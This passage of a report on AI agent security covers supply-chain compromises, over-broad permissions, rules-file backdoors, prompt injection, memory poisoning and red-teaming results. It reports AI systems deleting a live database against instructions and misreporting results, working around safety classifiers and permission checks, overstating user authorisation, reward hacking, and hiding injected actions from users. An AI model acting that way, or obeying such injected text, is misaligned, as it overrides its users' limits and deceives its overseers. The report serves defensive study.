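The attacker got in through CodeBuild, the AWS service that compiles and tests the extension. CodeBuild needs an access token to fetch source code from GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and an automated build may run the proposed code before anyone approves it. AWS (2025) found that the attacker used this route to read the token from the build system's memory. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions, which let the attacker add code directly to the extension's repository.

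The release process automatically included this code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Researchers warned about the code on 23 July, so the compromised version was available for six days.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the malicious code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

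There is no documented harm to customers. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing, while *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. They may only disagree about what counts as executing. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025), gives a medium severity score of 5.1 out of 10. It lists a low impact on integrity and none on availability, which would not fit a working attack that wiped computers. The score describes the broken code that AWS shipped and is a poor measure of how serious the breach could have been.

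AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It also made CodeBuild's memory harder to read. But it warned that code running in a build can reach anything the build environment can reach, and strongly recommended that projects stop automatically building proposals from people they don't trust.

### Whether the cause or the effect should decide the category

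Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Amazon Q attack as their example of ASI02, tool misuse, rather than ASI04, which covers the supply chain. They classify it by its intended effect, which was to make an agent use legitimate tools destructively. In the vulnerability record, it is listed by cause, as embedded malicious code. GitLab lists a compromised LiteLLM release from March 2026 under the same class of weakness.

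There is a good argument for classifying the incident by its effect, as "tool misuse", because programmers who installed the extension could act on that risk themselves. They had no control over Amazon's token, but they could restrict which commands the agent could run. That restriction would also help if the same prompt arrived through a web page or a document.

But as far as anyone has documented, no agent misused a tool, so the OWASP label describes only what the attacker intended. Restricting tools would not have kept the code out of the release. Anyone who used these labels to count incidents would underestimate how often attackers get in through the build.

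The cause should therefore decide the main category, with tool misuse as a second label. This follows the rule suggested for the GitHub exploit, which classifies an attack by the earliest condition that somebody could realistically have removed. Here that condition was the token's excessive permissions. They count as a build risk rather than a configuration risk because the token belonged to the system that built the agent, and the flaw was already in the extension when users received it.

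### The two LiteLLM compromises

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and in October.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three contributing factors. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so its build system fetched a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

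The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Some victims never chose to install LiteLLM, but used an agent framework or MCP server that installed it for them.

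LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible because it runs the registry and counted more than 119,000 downloads. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every one had fetched a malicious version.

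The number of real victims is less clear. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that the attack exposed over 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, so they do not show how many organisations lost data. At least one company, a startup called Mercor that recruits experts to help train AI models, has acknowledged an incident linked to the attack, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, calls the incident a major data breach.

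LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated its build steps and began signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). Attackers got in by a different route seven months later.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. The platform's agents needed GitHub access to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them a token from the account that owned all its repositories. On 10 October, an attacker used the old key to enter the platform and took this token.

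The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to redirect the release process to a malicious copy of the code. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked this at first, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Releases also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed up bug fixes, and the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed this rule anyway.

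LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. PyPI froze it within two hours, and the container images were gone an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz found about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen AWS credentials to test which AI models were accessible. This is evidence that users were harmed, although it does not show how many.

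LiteLLM temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. The attack began as a configuration risk for LiteLLM, because its agents had far more access than they needed, but it was a build risk for everyone who installed version 1.107.0 in an agent.

### What an inventory can show

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software, usually with their versions. The six agencies recommend that organisations refer to US government guidance on SBOMs when buying agents. If the procurement agent's developer had built it on the morning of 24 March, its SBOM might have listed LiteLLM 1.82.7. That entry would have looked normal at first, but once the news broke, the company could have searched its SBOMs and known within minutes that it had to replace its passwords.

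An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) records little about what an agent may do. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) give the example of an agent that uses a browser library. The SBOM lists the library, but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval. The paper proposes an additional inventory of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs, with links to existing inventories for details of software packages and training data.

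For the procurement agent, the combined inventories might look like this:

| Part | What the inventories would list | What they could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version and known training data | Whether poisoned data taught it to favour one supplier |
| Software packages | LiteLLM and other packages, with exact versions | Whether an attacker controlled a package's release process |
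| Payment tool | Source, permissions and a fingerprint of its description | Whether a supplier's email could persuade the agent to use it |
| Memory | What the agent stores, and for how long | Whether it would trust a false note about a bank account |
| Approval rule | A person approves payments above €5,000 | Whether the agent would split a €9,000 payment in two |

Dutta and Moharir tested their format on 13 open-source agents. In a comparison with existing inventories, it covered the equivalent of 14 out of 16 features, while ordinary SBOMs covered one. This is not very surprising, because they had designed the format to record most of those features. They also made 33 changes to the agents' inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software detected all of them. But all of these changes were to declared fields. The software would not detect a new permission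 if the developer forgot to record it.

The format also produces a risk score. When Dutta and Moharir calculated the scores a second way, the two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, and say that it cannot certify an agent as safe.

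Comparing versions is probably the most useful part. If an update gives the procurement agent permission to change bank details, the company can stop the update until someone reviews it. The fingerprint would also reveal an edited tool description, which an ordinary SBOM would not show.

### Signatures and pinned versions

Signed provenance is a cryptographic record of where a piece of software came from and how it was built. According to PyPI, these records let users detect a release that did not come through a project's usual channel. They would have helped in March, when attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, but LiteLLM adopted the system that provides them only after the attack.

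The October release came through the usual channel, and its signature correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced it, but an attacker controlled the pipeline. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, which removed a key that attackers could steal. This change alone would probably not have prevented the October attack, because the pipeline would still have signed whatever it built.

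Pinning means specifying the exact version of each package instead of accepting the latest one. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by that attack because it used pinned packages. For stronger protection, developers can use a lock file that also records a fingerprint of each package, so the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed.

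Developers still have to update pinned packages eventually, and waiting too long leaves old security flaws in place. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI stopped each within three hours. A similar delay would not have been enough for Amazon Q, where the compromised version was available for six days. A cooldown works only if someone finds the malware before it ends, and urgent security fixes need an exemption.

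These safeguards must all be in place before the agent starts work. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells runtime controls for agents, note that an agent with a compromised package can still log in correctly, request only permitted actions and leave accurate records. Their system does not yet check an agent's components before allowing an action.

### Testing before release

Developers also need to test the agent, because inventories and signatures cannot show how a model will behave. The agencies recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They recommend doing this in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no real damage. Testers could give the procurement agent a fake payment system and send it invoices with hidden instructions, wrong totals and false claims of approval.

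The agencies also suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt, because a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and accept it on the tenth. They recommend varying the agent's tools and level of autonomy, and testing it with and without other agents present. Developers should repeat the tests throughout development, since a new model or a reworded tool description can change the results.

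Testing is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If poisoned data has taught the agent to favour one supplier, testers will probably miss this unless that supplier appears in the test invoices. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would think to try. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good test results may not carry over to real work.

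Tests of the agent's decisions would probably have missed the LiteLLM malware too, since it could steal passwords while the agent processed invoices normally. Testers would have been more likely to catch it by watching the sandbox's network traffic and investigating every unfamiliar address, including one that looked like LiteLLM's own.

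## Risks from permissions, identity and settings

Even an agent built without flaws carries configuration risks, which depend on how an organisation sets it up. For example, a procurement agent that is fairly harmless when it can only read contracts and draft recommendations becomes dangerous if a company gives it the finance director's login.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with no attacker. A team in a hurry connects a procurement assistant through an existing service account, a login meant for software rather than a person, which already has broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has approved items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes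 automatically. The account's permissions allowed everything the agent did.

### How agents end up with too much access

Agents usually get excessive permissions because broad access is quicker to set up and causes no visible problems at first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

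An agent's access also tends to grow after launch, which the agencies call scope creep. For example, an administrator might add a permission to process one unusual invoice and forget to remove it, or expand a role that the agent shares. Trust between agents can also extend access. If a payment agent accepts whatever the procurement agent approves, anyone who takes over the procurement agent can also make payments, even though nobody changed either agent's permissions.

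Unneeded access matters more for an agent than for a clerk, who will probably never open the payroll files that an old role still lets them see. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that an agent with a broad goal may try many ways to reach it and use tools or data that nobody expected. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to get more access. A company therefore has to clean up old credentials across its systems as well as restrict the agent's own. LiteLLM had not done enough of either before the October attack.

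Many teams connect agents to services with an API key, a secret string that a program presents when it makes a request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds a copy can call the service. People often leave copies unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share one key, the company cannot cut off one without cutting off all five, and its records may not show which agent did what.

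An attacker who steals the procurement agent's key can also impersonate that agent to the payment system. The agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not flag the impersonation until something clearly abnormal happens.

Some users give an agent their password, or run it on their laptop under their own account. The agent then has all the user's permissions, and logs record its actions as the user's. Companies can forbid their staff to do this, but an online shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to distinguish them from the customers.

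### The procurement scenario step by step

The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these faults. The currency converter and the payment agent below are additions that make it more concrete.

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives its agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The agent needs to read contracts to check prices, but it can also change them.
2. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
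3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent. A payment agent, for example, stops checking invoices that the procurement agent has approved.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, such as a currency converter. The converter has no authority to pay anyone, so nobody has guarded it closely.
5. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments with its own authority.
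6. The logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. No alert goes off, and the organisation takes longer to discover the fraud.

In step 5 the agent is a confused deputy, meaning that someone with few privileges gets a trusted agent to do what they could not do themselves. This doesn't require hacking. An employee who cannot open the salary records might ask an HR agent for "a quick summary of what my team earns", and the agent might provide it because its own login can open the records.

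Replacing a stolen key locks the thief out, but it does not fix a confused deputy. In step 5, the attacker never had the procurement agent's key, so if the key were replaced, the agent would carry on as before with the new one.

The organisation could have stopped the attack at several points. If the agent had had read-only access to contracts, it could not have changed them, and a separate check in front of the payment system could have caught the payments. The agencies also advise organisations to validate what tools send back. If the system accepts only a number from the currency converter, an attacker who controls the converter cannot send the agent instructions, though they can still falsify the exchange rate.

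The scenario is no evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but the GitHub exploit also turned an agent into a confused deputy.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Delegation transfers some of one party's authority to another, as when an employee asks the procurement agent to pay an invoice on their behalf. Ordinary software has long had to handle all three, but delegation is harder with agents because the employee may describe the job in one vague sentence.

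Suppose Maria, who may approve payments of up to €5,000 for her department, asks an agent with a €20,000 limit to pay an €8,000 invoice. If the payment system checks only the agent's identity, the payment goes through and Maria has exceeded her authority, perhaps unintentionally. If it checks only Maria's identity, it applies the right limit but cannot distinguish her requests from the agent's.

The safest rule is to allow only what falls within every relevant set of permissions:

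allowed actions = what the agent may do ∩ what the user may do ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means "and also within". Under this rule the system refuses both the €8,000 payment and the employee's request for salary data. The agencies' advice supports this approach. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys, and that a registry tie the identity to approved roles. The system should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Any delegation without prior approval should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

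The rule has two weaknesses. First, if Maria asks the agent to deal with a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions, a fraudulent payment of €4,000 would be within her limit and might look like part of the task. David C relays a rule that covers this case better, under which an LLM's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Second, an agent that runs overnight on a schedule has no user whose permissions could limit it. Bradshaw wants every agent to have a named sponsor and a bounded mandate, which would at least make someone responsible for setting those limits.

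### Checking permissions once or every time

A system can check an agent's permissions when the agent starts, at intervals, or at every request. This choice matters most when a company needs to withdraw access quickly.

Suppose the procurement agent starts at 09:00, someone notices strange payments, and an administrator revokes the agent's access at 10:00. If the agent makes a payment every five minutes, the damage after that depends on the kind of check:

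| Check | How long access lasts after 10:00 | Payments still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Once at start-up, with the answer stored until the session ends at 17:00 | 7 hours | About 84 |
| Whenever a 15-minute token expires | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 3 |
| At every request | No time | 0 |

A token is a digital pass that a program shows to a service. A service that accepts valid tokens without checking whether they have been revoked will keep accepting them until they expire. The 15-minute limit holds only if the system that issues new tokens looks up the agent's current permissions each time. If it renews tokens automatically without that check, short lifetimes do little to prevent delays in revoking access.

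The agencies describe the problem in the first row as a stale "allow" decision and recommend that a central service verify identity and authorisation for each request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) sets a more flexible aim, that organisations should be able to isolate and revoke a compromised agent "within operational limits". Each organisation has to set its own limit. Seven hours is too long for an agent that makes payments but might be acceptable for one that books meeting rooms.

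Live checks add a small delay to every action and make the agent depend on the checking service. If that service fails, the company must either stop the payments or let them through unchecked. The agencies' general advice is that agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, which favours stopping the payments. A sensible compromise for the procurement agent would be to use short-lived tokens for reading contracts and a live check for every payment.

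Even a live check only establishes that the agent has permission at that moment. A reader commenting on NIST's post points out that an agent can switch tools or find another path to its goal, with valid authorisation at each step, and still exceed the authority that someone originally granted. For example, an employee asks the agent to correct a supplier's postal address, and the agent also changes the bank account because both are in the same record. A separate permission for bank details would prevent this, if somebody thought to create it beforehand.

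### Separating agents from one another

Segmentation means dividing a system so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the rest. In the agencies' customer-support scenario, the system is not segmented, so the attacker can move from the support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If each agent had run in its own environment with its own credentials, the attacker would have needed a second way in.

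The agencies suggest dividing work into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the procurement system, a reader could open suppliers' emails and an actuator could make payments, but neither would have the other's access. They also want agents to have no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase the evidence.

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts works only if the handoff between them is narrow. A free-text summary can carry hidden instructions from one to the other. Passing only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount leaves an attacker far less room to insert them.

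### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's cybersecurity centre would build example systems in its laboratories from commercially available products, then publish a practical guide. The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used the comments in its August post on bad habits, which it followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

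Much was still unsettled when the February paper came out. In it, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment, and how an agent can prove it has authority for a specific action. They also ask about combined data. Maria may be allowed to open each contract in the database, but a table of every supplier's prices could be far more sensitive than any single contract, and a system that checks only one document at a time would miss this.

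The OpenID Foundation (2026), which works on identity standards, told NIST in its response that users and agents rely on identity systems for detailed answers, but that the infrastructure that should supply them is still maturing.

Existing standards still cover a good deal. In the table below, the middle column is based on the two NIST documents, and the last column adds some limits that follow from each standard's purpose.

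| Standard | What it supplies | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Tokens that give a program limited access; MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation | Traditional permissions can be broad, and a thief can use an ordinary stolen token |
| OpenID Connect | A common way to confirm a user's identity, built on OAuth | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
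| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running programs, including agents | What the identified agent may do |
| SCIM | Automatic creation, updating and removal of identities across systems | Authentication and authorisation |
| DPoP | A link between a token and a secret key, so that a stolen token is not enough | Misuse by the agent that properly holds the key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions in place of broad ones | Which details a company should require |
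| AuthZEN | A standard way to ask an outside service for a decision | The policy behind the decision |

These specifications could be combined to control a €4,000 payment. SPIFFE identifies the running agent, and OAuth gives it a token to act for Maria. A rich authorisation request limits the token to one payment of up to €4,000 to one supplier, and DPoP makes the token useless to a thief who lacks the agent's key. The payment system then uses AuthZEN to get a central service's decision on whether to proceed. If the procurement agent hands the job to a payment agent, a newer specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to pass on the limits and narrow them along the way.

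That would be a great improvement on a shared API key, but it would not stop every fraud. If a supplier's email contains a false account number and the agent copies it into the request, the money goes to the wrong account even though each standard works as designed. The company still needs a list of verified accounts, or a person who phones the supplier.

Another limit of the planned NIST project is that it will initially cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources. If a supplier's agent contacts the procurement agent to negotiate a price, the company will not yet have guidance from the project on how to identify the supplier's agent or decide what it may do.

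### Settings files that also carry instructions

The settings discussed so far are permissions and boundaries that people choose. AI coding tools often keep settings in ordinary files that an agent can read and sometimes edit, which makes it harder to separate configuration from the text the agent processes while working.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. Programmers use rules files to tell a coding assistant how to work on a project, for example which style to follow. Researchers at the security company Pillar put malicious instructions in such a file and hid them using Unicode characters that a model can process but a person reading the file cannot see.

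In the test that SC Media describes, the researchers asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor for a web page. Both assistants followed the instruction in the hidden text to add a script from an outside source. The text described the script as company policy and included an instruction not to mention it, and neither assistant mentioned it in its reply. Cursor told the researchers that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its platform.

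People can only take responsibility for instructions they can see, although Cursor is right that a tool that follows a project's rules file is working as intended. GitHub (2025) partly addressed this in May by showing a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. Readers must still open the file in a suitable editor and decide whether the characters are necessary. The warning also doesn't help against a harmful instruction in plain English that nobody reads.

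In the "IDEsaster" findings of December 2025, by contrast, harmful text leads the agent to change the settings. An IDE is an editor with built-in tools for programming. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found over 30 vulnerabilities in more than ten AI coding tools. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, an interview with Marzouk, says that 24 of the findings received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

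The Hacker News (2025) explains two of the attacks. In one, an injected prompt makes the agent edit a settings file that contains the location of one of the editor's helper programs, such as the one that checks PHP code. The agent replaces it with the location of a program the attacker wants to run, and the editor later starts that program as its helper.

The other attack steals data. An injected prompt makes the agent read a sensitive file and then write a JSON data file that refers to a schema, a description of the file's expected contents, on a website the attacker controls. When the editor automatically requests the schema, the request carries the stolen data to the attacker. The agent needs only legitimate tools for reading and writing files, and never has to send anything itself.

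These features were reasonably safe when only people edited the settings. Marzouk traces the problem to older editor software, which many of the AI tools are built on and which was designed without autonomous agents in mind. The findings show that such attacks are possible, but not how many users have been attacked this way. Resilient Cyber notes that some of the techniques need only fairly simple prompts and publicly known methods.

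Both cases are hard to classify. Karliner calls the Rules File Backdoor a supply chain attack because a poisoned file can spread from project to project, but it also works through prompt injection, a runtime risk. If we classify risks by the earliest condition that could have been removed, it is mainly a configuration risk for a team that adopts a stranger's rules file without checking it. Teams could check even before GitHub's warning, because some editors highlight hidden characters.

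IDEsaster depends on the agent being able to change settings without approval, a condition that can be removed. This is a configuration risk if users can switch that ability off, but a build risk if only the vendor can. The vendors' responses differed in a similar way. Several findings in Cursor and Roo Code have CVE numbers and so are treated as product flaws, whereas Claude Code's developer addressed the same two attacks with a security warning, which leaves more of the decision to the user.

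Teams should review settings files as carefully as code, and an agent should need a person's approval to edit any file that affects what it or its editor may run. Otherwise, an agent with permission to write files can in effect give itself more permissions.

### What tight permissions cost

Tight permissions make an agent slower and less useful. If the procurement agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, an urgent invoice from a new supplier has to wait. If the agent can read only one department's contracts, it cannot detect that another department buys the same paper for half the price. Nobody can foresee every permission a legitimate task will need, so a company that grants very few at first will keep interrupting useful work.

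Asking a person to approve every action scales badly. If an agent handles 200 invoices a week and makes five tool calls for each, a person who spends ten seconds on each approval would need nearly three hours a week and wouldn't have time to check anything properly. If the company requires approval for only the 20 largest payments, the same person can spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour.

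NIST compares approval fatigue to an attack on logins in which criminals send a user one approval notification after another until the user accepts one. Approvals given that way no longer show that anyone really agreed to the action. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy. A person would approve a set of actions in advance, such as reading three specific contracts and paying a specific invoice, instead of approving each step.

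Liu and colleagues' risk rubric gives a rough idea of how much a company reduces risk by accepting a less useful agent. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, while one that can only create or change documents scores 2. Removing the procurement agent's payment rights would therefore lower its tier only if nothing else scores 3, and its access to outside systems might still do so.

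Companies also have to consider what employees will do if the approved agent is too restricted. Many developers prefer to run agents on their own machines, under their own accounts, because it is convenient. NIST expects this to continue and suggests running local agents in sandboxes. For consumer services, it says the secure option must also be easy to use, or people will keep sharing their passwords.

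## Risks from what an agent does while running

Runtime risks come from what an agent reads, decides and does while it works, so they remain even when its code is clean and its permissions are narrow. The procurement agent can pay a fraudulent invoice because an outsider's email redirected it, or pay a legitimate invoice twice with no attacker involved. Companies have to plan for both, because a filter for hostile text will not catch an agent's own mistake.

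### How an outsider redirects an agent

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
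3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive details and puts them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak as a leak with zero user interaction. An employee does have to ask Copilot something, but doesn't have to open the email containing the injected instructions or click a link. The researchers who demonstrated the leak avoided Microsoft's filter for injected prompts partly by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

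Memory poisoning works more slowly. Suppose a supplier's email in March says the company has agreed to skip phone checks for this supplier, and the agent saves this as a note. In April, a second email gives a new bank account, and the agent pays into it without a phone check because of the note.

A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to detect the fraud, because the March email contains no request and the April email is a normal business message. Deleting the March email doesn't help, because the note remains. If the agent handles 200 invoices a week and the fraud goes unnoticed for four weeks, the company has 800 invoices to recheck.

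The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that agents consider how much to trust each data source. An agent can do this for its memory only if the scaffolding records where each note came from. A company could then let the agent remember a supplier's delivery times from an email, but accept payment rules only from the company's finance staff.

### Harm with no attacker

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented records and misreported test results.

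Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development. Until then, little more than a sentence in the agent's context had protected Lemkin's data. If an incident is classified by the earliest condition that could have been removed, the missing separation makes this mainly a build risk, with runtime as a second label. The incident still shows that, when nothing stops it, an agent may go beyond its instructions at runtime and then give a false account of the result.

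An agent can also misread a request. Asked to "tidy up the supplier list", the procurement agent might delete suppliers that still have open contracts. The agencies expect such errors when people define tasks poorly, and warn that an agent may chain tools in unexpected ways that turn a small error into a large one.

An agent that exploits a loophole, by contrast, may have understood the task well enough. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in environments that had not been part of the training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs.

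Anthropic also monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. All of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal.

These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At the same rate, a procurement agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a week would produce up to about five such cases a year. This estimate is rough because a completion is not the same as a tool call, and the reported rate counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

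Some failures can result from either an attack or a mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. An attacker can exploit this with a false claim, and an employee who is mistaken about their authority can cause the same harm.

### What NIST's hijacking experiment found

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment using AgentDojo. This test framework from ETH Zurich simulates office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, an agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The agent counts as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's task.

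The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than most models. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

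The new attacks also worked on the tasks the testers had held back, so they did not depend on the details of the tasks used to write them. They worked in the other three settings too. But the testers had tailored them to one model, so the experiment mainly shows that resistance to old attacks does not reliably predict resistance to new ones.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Across five attacker goals, such as running a malicious script or sending out a login code, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed almost every time.

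### Measurements on newer models

The 81% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, is out of date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with 13 later models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

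In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. For example, an injected email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A user who saw only the summary would have no reason to look for the message.

These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they include every failed attempt by participants of varying skill. They also do not estimate how often attacks succeed in real life, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess.

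CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who defeats a robust model may therefore be able to compromise several weaker ones with little extra effort.

In Anthropic's tests from September 2026, the result depended heavily on the attacker. The figures below are for models that reason before they answer.

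| Test | What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Automated attacker, coding tasks | Successful attempts | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Stronger automated attacker, same tasks | Successful attempts | 90.93% | 56.87% |
| Stronger attacker, with injection probes on | Successful attempts | 18.21% | 12.80% |

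The probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They help a great deal, but with them on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. This attacker had two advantages that a criminal would rarely have. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios, and it had 200 attempts at each, so Anthropic calls the test highly permissive.

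The same model can look almost immune to prompt injection in one test and vulnerable in another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The stronger coding attacker later hijacked the same model in about nine in ten attempts when the probes were off.

Comparing developers is even harder. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection in October 2026, which means it failed almost three in every hundred tests. VentureBeat found earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a Gemini 4 model. PromptArmor sells security services, but its finding is consistent with the other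 results.

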